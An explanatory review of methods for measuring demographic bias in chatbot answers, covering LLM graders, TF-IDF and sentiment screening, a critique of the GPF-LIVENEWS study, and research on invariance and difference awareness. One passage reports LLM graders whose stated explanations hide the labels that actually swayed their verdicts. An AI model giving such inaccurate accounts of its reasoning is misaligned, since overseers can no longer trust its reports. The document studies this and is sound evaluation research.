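Eloundou and colleagues paid 454 people to make about 13,000 judgments, on roughly 50 pairs of answers for each attribute. Half the raters in each gender or race comparison belonged to each of the two groups. The table compares the grader's ratings with the average human rating:

| What the grader judged | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
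| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |

An uninformative grader would have a correlation of about 0 and get the direction right about half the time. The direction is less meaningful when a rating is near zero, because a tiny change can reverse it. The grader was therefore good at judging gender stereotypes but poor at judging Hispanic–White ones, which makes the study's low rates of racial stereotypes less reassuring.

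Two choices in the study's design raised the correlation of 0.86. The researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of the grader's ratings, so strong stereotypes were much more common than in ordinary chats, and having clear cases at both ends raises a correlation. Averaging 40 people's ratings also raises it, by smoothing out individual disagreements. The correlation doesn't show how often people would agree with the grader in the rare cases where it flags a stereotype in an ordinary chat.

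The grader, GPT-4o, could also assign full confidence where people were divided. In one pair of ChatGPT answers correcting the sentence "I are to finish this", it assigned a 100% probability that the answer explaining the error used simpler language, but 55% of people preferred the answer that mostly gave corrected sentences.

Changing the grader sometimes improved agreement with human ratings. For Hispanic–White stereotypes, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, twice that of GPT-4o, while Claude 3 Opus had 0.00. On gender, Llama was slightly worse than GPT-4o. An evaluator should therefore validate a grader separately for each attribute. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise found that averages across groups hid opposite effects of demographic instructions.

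### Bias in the graders themselves

A grader that is told who received each answer may base its judgment on the identity instead of the text. When Eloundou and colleagues first told GPT-4o which group each answer was for, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved much of the problem by hiding the groups and having the grader determine which answer would fit which stereotype. They also showed the grader each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

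Some newer work still reveals the groups to the grader. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the grading prompt tells Claude Opus 4.8 which of two equally qualified candidates belongs to the privileged group, and that any difference in outcome reflects demographics alone. A rerun with the order reversed showed that position also mattered. The defense for revealing the groups is that the grader only records which candidate an answer favors. That is reasonable for a clear choice between two people, but it would be risky for advice, where the grader has to decide whether a difference matters.

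*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such labels affect a verdict. Six models chose the better of two answers or stories, each with a made-up label for its author, and the researchers then swapped the labels. Gender labels moved the choices by at most 6 percentage points, and the effects of ethnicity labels were small and inconsistent. Age labels had larger effects. Claude 3 Haiku chose a story 29 points more often when its author was labelled old. The largest shift was 74 points, for Qwen3-235B when a story's author was labelled educated.

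The graders' explanations did not show what had influenced their choices. Qwen3 mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations for the stories, despite the 74-point shift. On factual questions, it mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. These labels described the author, not the person receiving advice, and the models are now old. Still, evaluators can run the same label swap on any current grader, and should do so before trusting its explanations.

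Hiding the user's identity from a grader isn't always enough, because the answer may contain other clues to it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gave three models identical Spanish requests from users with Chilean names that suggest high or low social status. Model graders then rated the anonymized answers. For employment questions, GPT-4o mini's answers to high-status names were rated 0.26 standard deviations more helpful. But the grader's rank correlation with human helpfulness ratings was only 0.42, on 198 answers. The human ratings covered only GPT-4o mini and came from five people, four of whom co-wrote the paper. Random grading errors would make the measured gap too small, but a grader biased toward the style of answers written for high-status users could create a gap.

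Graders can also be inconsistent. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini grade 200 answers twice at a temperature of 0, and 12 of them got a different stereotype label the second time. Most of these were long answers whose bias scores were close to the cutoff. Reporting the score with each label would show which labels are borderline.

Human checks can also mislead if raters see the grader's verdict. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), the majority human label for social bias agreed with the grader's at a rate of 0.79. After annotators reviewed the disagreements with the grader's label and reasoning visible, the rate rose to 0.97. The study treats the second figure as a measure of whether the label was acceptable, not as independent agreement. Some annotators may have noticed something they had missed, but others may have deferred to the grader. Raters should therefore finish their own judgments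 before seeing the grader's.

The questions that raters and graders answer also matter. *StereoTales* (2026) asks people separately whether an association reinforces a harmful stereotype and whether it is common in real life, so a rater can answer yes to both. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), one set of grading rules penalizes answers that assume different competence because of an attribute, and another rewards answers that use the attribute well. To give a high score for good use, the grader must name the specific claim that improves the answer. For advice to a senior, these two sets of rules are more informative than a single question about bias.

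### What each method costs

The methods differ greatly in how much work they need. The table shows the work for one response bundle with nine identities and five answers for each. The human row uses one pair of answers for every two identities, with 40 raters per pair as in the study by Eloundou and colleagues:

| Method | Work for one bundle |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 45 texts to embed, then simple arithmetic |
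| Sentiment model | 45 texts to score |
| Model grader, five pairs of answers for every two identities, both orders | 360 comparisons |
| Claim comparison | 45 texts to split, then 1,980 checks of one answer's claims against another answer |
| Human raters | 1,440 judgments, about $1,000 |

The last figure assumes the $0.50 per judgment that Eloundou and colleagues paid, plus platform fees of about 43%. At those rates, their human study cost about $10,000.

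Embeddings and sentiment models are the practical choice for screening because they take little enough compute to run on every bundle. Claim comparison needs about 45 times as many operations as embedding the answers, and each operation requires a large language model. In the persona test, it improved overall accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.70. The evaluator should still set the cutoff separately for each demographic dimension, or the screen could miss most age differences, as cosine similarity did in that test. The evaluator should also examine some low-scoring bundles more closely, since a reversed recommendation may hardly change their scores.

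A small classifier trained to detect bias could supplement the screen. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested such detectors on 46,781 texts and found that small, specially trained models can do well, but their accuracy varied between demographic groups and they had trouble with texts that target several groups at once. These detectors also assess each text separately, so they can't detect that only the senior got discouraging advice if the advice contains no slur or stereotype.

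Claim comparison is better suited to diagnosis. Once a bundle looks suspicious, its list of unsupported and contradicted claims shows what one reader was told and another wasn't. If one identity stands out, comparing its five answers with the other 40 takes 200 comparisons, instead of the 990 needed to compare every pair. A model grader that isn't shown the identities can then judge whether the difference fits a stereotype and in which direction. Human raters should check the cases that matter most, and enough others to estimate how often the grader is wrong for each group.

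## A live-news monitoring study, read closely

*GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque and colleagues, May 2026), the study behind the jobs-report example, used only lightweight screening methods, TF-IDF vectors and VADER, to score every response bundle. The pilot included no human ratings. Some of the published figures seem inconsistent with the definitions of the two scores and may come from a different statistic.

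### 294 prompts for each news item

For every BBC or Reuters item, the test combines 42 identities, spread across six dimensions, with seven types of prompt to make 294 prompts. Haque and colleagues call the prompt types Impact, Significance, Community Perspective, Worldview/Values, Bias Check, Policy/Action and Emotional Response.

The study ran the test on four batches of news with 23 commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accessed in March 2026. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all now have successors. Both scores were available for 3,718 of the 3,864 possible bundles. It is unclear how many models were tried, because the main text mentions 26, three of which gave no usable results, but the appendix lists 31.

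A system prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't see, required every model to explain the impact of the news on demographic groups "in short, clear, and empathetic terms". If a group was unaffected, the model had to respectfully explain why. It also had to avoid "generic or vague statements".

A model that gave the senior and the student the same account of the jobs report would come close to disobeying these instructions. The semantic results therefore partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to personalize, and the same model might vary its answers much less in a product without it. The request for empathy probably also makes the answers warmer for everyone.

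### Differences between vendors, prompts and news batches

These are the averages for each vendor, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Vendor | Models | Semantic figure | Sentiment figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 0.041 (0.032–0.050) | 0.517 (0.497–0.537) |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.052 (0.043–0.061) | 0.489 (0.473–0.505) |
| Google | 7 | 0.056 (0.040–0.072) | 0.541 (0.514–0.568) |

The semantic intervals all overlap. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but t-tests reconstructed from the intervals give p-values of about 0.06 for OpenAI against Anthropic and 0.08 for OpenAI against Google. Neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

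Scores vary more between models from the same vendor than between vendors. Among models with good coverage, Google has both the lowest semantic dispersion score (0.031, for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash) and the highest (0.081, for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite). The five lowest-scoring models are mostly recent and the five highest-scoring are mostly older, so a vendor's average depends heavily on how many of its older models are in the sample.

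The scores also depend on the choice of news. In the first batch, Google averaged 0.070 and Anthropic 0.045, but in the second, Google averaged 0.060 and Anthropic 0.065. OpenAI was lowest in all four batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.041 between batches, so a single batch gives little information about that model. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the standard deviation was only 0.004.

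Policy/Action prompts had the highest semantic score overall, 0.072, and the highest for each of the three vendors. The other six types scored between 0.040 and 0.053. The higher score for Policy/Action is plausible, because advice about what to do often depends on the user's circumstances. Among combinations of dimension and prompt type, geography with Policy/Action was highest, at 0.091. Religion with Worldview/Values was lowest, at 0.026, which is odd because answers for a Buddhist and a Catholic would seem likely to differ most on questions about values.

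The sentiment figures vary little. All six dimensions lie between 0.502 and 0.522, and all seven prompt types between 0.503 and 0.521. Even the Emotional Response prompts, at 0.517, barely differ from Policy/Action, at 0.510. Chance variation would produce the same pattern. Haque and colleagues conclude that models change what they emphasize more than the sentiment they express, but figures that are close together can all be large. If 0.51 is a range on VADER's scale, it is more than the distance between a neutral sentence and "The book was good", which scores 0.44.

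### What remains when the identity stays the same

The study includes several controls, and they give very different pictures of content and tone:

| Condition | Bundles | Semantic figure | Sentiment figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real identities | 3,718 | 0.050 | 0.513 |
| Real identities, reworded prompts | 1,854 | 0.048 | 0.511 |
| Random labels, such as "Group A" | 1,288 | 0.023 | 0.501 |
| No identity | 644 | 0.018 | 0.496 |
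| Repeats of the same prompt | 504 | 0.014 | 0.492 |

Repeating the same prompt produces 28% of the main semantic figure, so most of that figure is not within-identity noise. For sentiment, repeats produce 0.492 out of 0.513, or 96%, so almost the whole figure appears without any change of identity. The remaining 0.021 could be a small identity effect. It could also arise because Haque and colleagues repeated only a subset of the prompts, which may have had a different mix of models or news.

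The identity-free row is probably a second measure of noise. It has 644 bundles, one for each combination of 23 models, four batches and seven prompt types. A single answer has no spread, so each bundle presumably contains several answers to the same identity-free prompt.

Random labels test the effect of changing a label that has no social meaning. They produce a semantic figure of 0.023, nearly half the main figure of 0.050. This is the closest the study comes to a paraphrase baseline, but it is probably too low. "Group A" gives a model nothing to personalize, so the model may give a stock answer. The TF-IDF tool that Haque and colleagues used also ignores one-letter words by default, so it treats "Group A" and "Group B" as the same text, while "Buddhist" and "Catholic" count as different and heavily weighted words. Some of the gap between 0.023 and 0.050 may therefore come from answers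 that repeat the user's identity.

Haque and colleagues reworded each prompt type and then asked it again for the whole list of identities, so the reworded bundles still contain every difference between identities. Their score of 0.048 is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one exact wording. But it isn't a paraphrase baseline, so the 0.002 left after subtracting it from 0.050 doesn't measure the effect of identity.

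Haque and colleagues also compared types of news. Semantic dispersion was 0.039 for topics such as sports and weather, where identity should matter little, and 0.058 for topics such as labor and immigration, which affect groups differently. Models do seem to vary their answers more on the second type, but the first still shows about two thirds as much variation. The two categories together contain all 3,718 bundles, yet their weighted average is 0.052, not the overall figure of 0.050. Rounding can't explain the difference, so the rows may come from slightly different versions of the data.

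### Replacing the scorers

To check whether the results depend on TF-IDF and VADER, Haque and colleagues rescored the same bundles with a neural sentence encoder and a transformer sentiment classifier. The new semantic figures correlated with the originals at 0.82, and the new sentiment figures at 0.79. Policy/Action remained the highest-scoring prompt type, and the combinations with the highest original semantic figures stayed near the top.

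Correlations of this size are better evidence for the broad averages than for a list of suspicious bundles. If the figures were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.82 would mean that only about half of the bundles in one scorer's top 5% were also in the other's. Repeated labels could also affect both scorers.

One row of the robustness table looks wrong. The semantic correlation is 0.82 when only the encoder changes but 0.80 when the sentiment classifier changes as well. The two values should be identical because the semantic score doesn't use the sentiment classifier. The sentiment correlation similarly drops from 0.79 to 0.77 when the encoder changes. These discrepancies are small, but they are another reason to recalculate the tables before relying on them.

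### Why 0.05 is too small for a TF-IDF distance

A cosine distance of 0.05 between two TF-IDF vectors means nearly identical wording. Suppose two answers each contain 100 distinct words, all with equal weight. Their cosine similarity is then the share of words they have in common, so a distance of 0.05 means they share 95 of the 100.

That is very hard to believe when the models wrote separate answers for an ultra-rich reader, a student and a senior citizen, and were told to avoid generic statements. Even answers that gave the same advice would normally differ in more than 5 words out of 100. If each answer also named its reader, those labels alone could account for much of the 0.05.

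The figure for repeated prompts, 0.014, would mean that two answers share between 98 and 99 words out of 100. This could happen if the models ran at a temperature close to zero, but the sentiment figure for repeats, 0.492, would then be hard to explain. If that figure is a range, answers with almost the same words would differ in tone by about half a point on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas nearly identical texts should usually get nearly identical VADER scores.

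### The silhouette score

The silhouette score, which Haque and colleagues use as a secondary check, would naturally produce both figures. An algorithm called k-means first sorts the answers in a bundle into two clusters, and the silhouette score then measures how clearly separated the clusters are. The score may be a holdover from *MonitorLLM*, the 2025 project that began this line of work and tested nine models using live news and the same prompt framework.

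For each item, a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all items. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap. This is the formula in scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a function in the Python library that Haque and colleagues used for TF-IDF. An item alone in its cluster has no a, so Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering*, follow the usual convention of giving it 0.

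Suppose six answers have evenly spaced sentiment scores. Call their positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. K-means puts the lowest three in one cluster and the highest three in the other. The answer at 0 is on average 1.5 steps from its own cluster and 4 steps from the other, so its silhouette is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The answer at 1 has a = 1 and b = 3, which gives 0.667, and the answer at 2 has a = 1.5 and b = 2, which gives 0.25. The upper three mirror these values, so the average is

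$$\frac{0.625 + 0.667 + 0.25}{3} = 0.514$$

The size of a step doesn't matter. Doubling every distance doubles a and b alike, and the fraction stays the same. As a result, the silhouette score can't distinguish a trivial difference in tone from an enormous one:

| Six sentiment scores | Range | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.514 |
| −1.0, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.514 |
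| 0.59 once, 0.60 five times | 0.01 | 0.833 |
| 0.50 three times, 0.51 three times | 0.01 | 1.000 |

*Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020) notes that researchers often take a silhouette score above 0.5 as evidence of clusters. Six evenly spaced values reach that threshold although they contain no clusters. K-means returns two clusters because the user asked for two, and *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns that many algorithms produce clusters whether or not the data contain any. The highest score a dataset can reach also depends on its structure, so Sträng and Dinh consider raw silhouette values hard to interpret.

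Whole answers behave differently from points on a line. Suppose six answers are all 0.60 apart. Then a and b are equal for every answer, and the silhouette score is 0. If the answers form two clusters of three, with distances of 0.57 inside the clusters and 0.60 between them, the score is 0.03/0.60 = 0.05. The dispersion of the six answers is then 0.588, almost 12 times as large. So answers can share few words and still have a silhouette score of only 0.05.

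### Do the tables contain silhouette scores?

The published numbers suggest that the semantic figures are close to 0 because the answers in a bundle are all roughly equally far apart, and that the sentiment figures are close to 0.5 because k-means typically produces about that value when it splits a few numbers in two. If so, repeated answers to one prompt would also score about 0.5, however little their tone varied.

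The six dimensions provide another clue. If the sentiment figure is a range, the repeats imply that most of it is chance, so it should be about 28% larger for nine identities than for five. The published figures grow by only 3%. The next table shows the silhouette score of evenly spaced values for each list length, and the ranges that chance would produce if the political figure of 0.502 were a typical chance range:

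| Dimension | Identities | Published sentiment figure | Silhouette of evenly spaced scores | Expected chance range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 5 | 0.502 | 0.468 | 0.502 |
| Geography | 6 | 0.511 | 0.514 | 0.547 |
| Race | 7 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.584 |
| Religion | 7 | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.584 |
| Gender and sexuality | 8 | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.614 |
| Socioeconomic | 9 | 0.519 | 0.540 | 0.641 |

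All six published figures are within 0.035 of the silhouette scores. Part of this agreement must be luck, because real sentiment scores are rarely evenly spaced. The mismatch with the ranges is more informative because the socioeconomic figure is 0.12 too low to match its range.

The mean absolute deviation, which Haque and colleagues also calculate, would grow by only about 5%, so it can't be ruled out this way. But for the deviation to average 0.5 on VADER's scale, a typical bundle would have to mix clearly negative and clearly positive answers, even when every answer came from the same prompt.

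There is also evidence against the silhouette reading. Haque and colleagues state that the range and the mean absolute deviation are their main measures of tone, and they describe the semantic figure as TF-IDF dispersion. The correlations after the change of scorers are surprisingly high for silhouette scores, which depend on the exact spacing of the values. Two sentiment models are unlikely to space the same answers alike, so a correlation of 0.79 is easier to explain if the scores measure the size of a gap.

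The released material includes score tables and scripts, so anyone can check which statistic the scoring code computes by running it on a made-up bundle with the sentiment scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. The output would be 0.05 if the statistic is the range, 0.015 if it is the mean absolute deviation and 0.514 if it is the silhouette score.

If the tables do contain silhouette scores, the high figure for Policy/Action prompts would mean that the answers fell somewhat more clearly into two clusters, but not necessarily that they moved further apart. The odd result for religion and values would make sense, because seven answers that each draw on a different faith may all be equally far apart, which gives a silhouette score near 0. The semantic score could therefore be low even for a model that tailors every answer completely. If a model gave everyone the same answer, it might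 get no score at all, because scikit-learn defines the measure only for two or more clusters. The sentiment scores would not measure how large the differences in tone were.

### A football game and the wrong group

The study's scores for the jobs report are hypothetical, introduced with "suppose", but it quotes real answers about a football game. The headline was that the Texans had scored 26 points in the fourth quarter to beat the Jaguars. A user's religion or income should hardly matter to such a story.

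GPT-3.5 and Llama models often told users that the game was unrelated to who they were, for example by calling it "not tied to your identity". DeepSeek tended to connect the game to the user's identity. It wrote that football is popular in many Hispanic communities, linked the comeback to the "grit and determination" of rural life, and said the story fitted conservative values. Some answers also mentioned money, describing the game as a temporary escape from daily stress.

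The system prompt explains some of this behavior. It allows a model to say that the news has no impact on a group, but it also requires an explanation and forbids vagueness. A model that invents a link between football and conservative values may be responding to that requirement. The Llama and DeepSeek models were part of a more limited test of 41 models, not the main results, which covered 23. Semantic scores in the limited test ranged from 0.026 to 0.134.

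One answer for a Hispanic user stated that the story "does not reinforce stereotypes about conservatives". Haque and colleagues attribute this to mixed-up prompt templates and acknowledge that it adds artificial variation. The model had no reason to mention conservatives if it received only the Hispanic user's prompt, so the test software probably put several groups into one prompt or recorded an answer under the wrong identity.

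An error like this can make an answer look like an outlier, and readers can't tell from the score that the software may have caused it. The frequency of these errors is unknown because someone has to read the answers to notice them. Automatically searching each answer for other groups' names would catch the most obvious cases, though it might also flag answers that compare groups for good reason.

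### Warnings against ranking, and a chart that ranks

Haque and colleagues describe their figures as measurements from one period, meant to show where human review is most needed, and warn repeatedly against treating them as fairness rankings. They point out that a high figure may reflect legitimate differences in how news affects people, and that a model with a low figure may give everyone equally bad answers.

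The appendix contains a chart that plots each model's average semantic figure against its variation between news batches, with the caption "Lower-left is better". The accompanying text calls models in that corner the most desirable "from a stability standpoint". Of the two, only low variation between batches is a reasonable measure of stability, since a model can tailor its answers strongly and still do so consistently from one batch to the next.

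The system prompt makes the caption even harder to defend. If models are instructed to explain what the news means for a particular group, the model with the lowest semantic figure could be the one that follows those instructions least. Without a "better" corner, the chart would still help an evaluator choose which models to examine, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose figure changed so much between batches.

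## When a difference between groups is a fault

Semantic dispersion and sentiment disparity measure how far answers differ, but not whether they should. A large difference can be good service, and a score of zero can hide bad advice:

| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ | Only the veteran hears about a benefit that only veterans can claim | A model suggests office jobs to a White man and activism to a Black trans woman |
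| Answers match | A student and a senior get the same steps for resetting a password | Every reader gets the same wrong retirement age |

Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to suggest jobs for people of different races, genders, religions and sexual orientations. For a White man, the suggestions included executive, software engineer, lawyer and farmer. For a Black trans woman, more than half of the suggestions related to her identity, such as diversity consultant, LGBTQ+ youth counselor and community organizer for trans rights. None of these is an insult, and a sentiment score could favor the trans woman, because "human rights advocate" may well sound more positive than "clerk". The harm is that the model narrowed her options by suggesting mostly jobs about her identity.

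Identical answers can also fail just one group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing store that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads. "The store can enforce its rule" is a fair answer for a job applicant in a baseball cap, but it could be wrong for one in a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion. If both applicants get that answer, the dispersion is 0.

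A high score is equally ambiguous. Haque and colleagues found higher semantic scores on news about labor and immigration, but these may be nothing more than useful tailoring.

### The same behavior, not the same words

One position is that a model should treat users alike unless their identity matters to the task. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, from October 2026, puts this in a form that suits free text:

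$$p(H(Y)=h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y)=h \mid x')$$

Here x and x′ are counterfactual prompts, Y is the model's answer, and H(Y) stands for the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Each kind of behavior h should be about equally likely for both users, but the wording can vary. Because H(Y) includes tone, a consistent gap in warmth would break the rule even if the advice were the same, unless the gap came from a biased sentiment scorer.

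The rule covers only questions to which identity is irrelevant. The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). A language model then labeled each pair, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

| Label | Pairs | What the answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
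| Dependent | 379 | Use the identity | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

The rule doesn't apply to about a third of the pairs. To label a pair "dependent", the labeler had to name the specific content that should differ. The researchers acknowledge that these labels are contestable value judgments, and they are withholding their grading rubrics to avoid presenting the labels as the truth.

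One practical argument for invariance is that a model given only a user's race or gender would have to base tailored advice mostly on generalizations about the group. Users who want tailored advice can also ask for it.

Requiring the same words would not achieve this. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to give each possible next word a similar probability under both versions of a prompt. The model did well on multiple-choice fairness tests, but its longer answers to the two versions started out alike and then diverged, and it inserted short phrases about the user's race or gender.

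### When equal treatment gives the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. The US military draft, for instance, has applied to men but not women, so a model that gives both the same answer about whether they could be drafted will misinform one group. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the idea that any difference between groups is a fault.

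They therefore built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer names one group, and in the other half, it is to treat the groups alike. Four benchmarks test factual knowledge of subjects such as employment law and asylum. The other four test value judgments, such as whether a Lakota or a White guest should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

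Suppose a model picks the right group in c of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in f of the 1,000 where they don't. Its two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{c}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{c}{c+f}$$

A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about 0.33 on both.

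Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to notice differences raised difference awareness, but they also led models to report differences where there were none.

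The results on facts are more convincing, although the legal benchmark's 2,000 questions are reworded versions of 66 scenarios. The value judgments are easier to dispute. For example, one benchmark counts it as correct to make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts but not White ones, which an opponent of affirmative action would consider wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of the values and advise against averaging scores across the eight benchmarks.

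Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up on the four value benchmarks in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, which included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked each model whether a difference was warranted before asking for its decision. Of the five ways of prompting they compared, this one produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

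Higher difference awareness doesn't by itself show good judgment, because a model can raise it by saying every time that a difference is warranted, even if it can't tell the cases apart. Llama 3 8B said that a difference was warranted in at least 98.9% of the questions on every benchmark, when the correct share was 50%. On two of the four benchmarks, its final decisions were also about the same whether Zhang and colleagues replaced its first answer with the correct one or with the opposite. The models had to answer with a single token, so they might do better if they could reason first.

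The two positions differ mainly in what they assume in unclear cases. The work on invariance leaves room for answers that should differ, and half of Wang and colleagues' questions call for equal treatment. For reviewing advice, equal treatment seems the better default, because anyone who defends a difference then has to explain its purpose. But the default shouldn't apply when a law, a medical fact or a practical need differs between users.

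Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to ignore identity where it is irrelevant and still use it where it matters. In the invariance study, training rewarded equal treatment only on the pairs labeled "invariant", and the quality of answers to the "dependent" pairs held up. Blanket instructions to ignore identity may therefore do more damage than selective training. Other language models graded the answers, and the model tested had only 4 billion parameters, so the result needs repeating on larger models.

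### How ignoring the user lowers the score

A developer can reduce both scores by making a model pay less attention to who the user is. The 2019 experiments of Huang and colleagues show how this happens. During training, they added a penalty to the model's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, d$$

The usual loss, L_LM, measures how badly the model predicts text. The penalty d is the cosine distance between the model's internal representations of two openings that differ in only one word, such as "baker" and "accountant". A larger λ puts more weight on making the two representations similar.

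Stronger penalties generally reduced the measured sentiment bias, but the text also lost its connection to the opening. These are the results for occupations in a model trained on news articles:

| λ | Continuations relevant to the opening | Continuations that mention the occupation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| 1 | 12.8% | 5.6% | 17.6 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 2.2% | 17.8 |
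| 100 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |

A continuation counted as relevant if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the opening's was above 0.4. This measure correlated with human ratings of relevance at 0.72, so the fall from 17.9% to 5.9% probably reflects a real loss of relevance. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), barely changed. A developer who checked only sentiment bias and perplexity would have thought the training had succeeded.

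In the extreme case, the model ignores the word "baker" and writes the same text about everyone. It then gets a perfect fairness score on the sentiment metric, but its text is useless to anyone who wanted to read about a baker. Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing differences only in the parts of the representation related to sentiment. At a similar level of fairness, this kept more of the text relevant, but relevance still fell as the penalty grew.

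The invariance researchers found the same trade-off in 2026. They first fine-tuned a general pretrained model on conversations that mentioned no people, and the resulting model treated groups alike but was unhelpful. Ordinary training for helpfulness improved its answers but widened the gaps between groups. One cause was the reward model, which scores answers during training. It tended to give an answer a higher score when the prompt named the group the answer had been written for, even if the answer contained no words for race or gender. The researchers' own methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of the gaps, but did not stop it.

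### When answers for one group are too alike

A model can also do harm by varying its answers too little within a group, which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) call flattening in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They compared answers from 3,200 people with answers from models told to answer as one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, in July and August 2023.

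For each question and identity, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source, removed the identity words, and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of answers. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity. For example, when asked what it is like to be non-binary, models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", but one human participant used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve the problem, because its text became incoherent before it was as varied as people's answers on most measures.

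The answers here stand for a whole group, so a low average means that the model makes many people sound the same. In advice to one person, a low average would be welcome because it would mean that the answers were consistent.

A chatbot that gives advice can also treat the members of a group as if they were all alike, for instance by assuming that every senior is retired and has savings. Sending the same prompt repeatedly can't reveal this. The evaluator could instead add details to the prompt, such as a full-time job or credit card debt, and check whether the advice to seniors changes as much as the advice to students does.

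Later studies support the 2023 finding. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models overstated how common the main opinion was within each subgroup. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. Lutz and colleagues collected characters' self-descriptions from five open models. Those of non-binary characters were generally the most alike, and those of male characters were among the most varied.

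Other work seems to find the opposite problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer survey questions as particular people. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate differences between groups rather than flattening them, and that larger models are no better.

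The two findings are compatible, because a model that always gives each group's majority answer can both flatten the variety within groups and exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose 55% of seniors and 45% of students agree with a statement. Age group then explains only 1% of the variation in their answers. If the model gives only the majority answers, every simulated senior agrees and every simulated student disagrees, so there is no variety within either group and age group explains 100% of the variation.

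Models can also predict differences between groups that don't show up in the groups' actual answers. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked people and two small models what they saw in abstract art and inkblots. A classifier trying to tell Republicans from Democrats by their answers was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 65% of the time when it used people's predictions of what each party's supporters would see, and 90% of the time when it used GPT-4o mini's predictions.

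A model can produce the right amount of difference between groups but put it between the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey in 164 combinations of model version, question and method. It measured how much the groups differed, and whether the same pairs of groups were far apart in the simulation as in the survey. The median score for matching pairs was 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even models that produced at least as much variation between groups as the survey rarely put it between the right groups. The study tested survey answers rather than advice, but dispersion can miss the same error in advice because it averages the distances between groups without checking which groups should be far apart.

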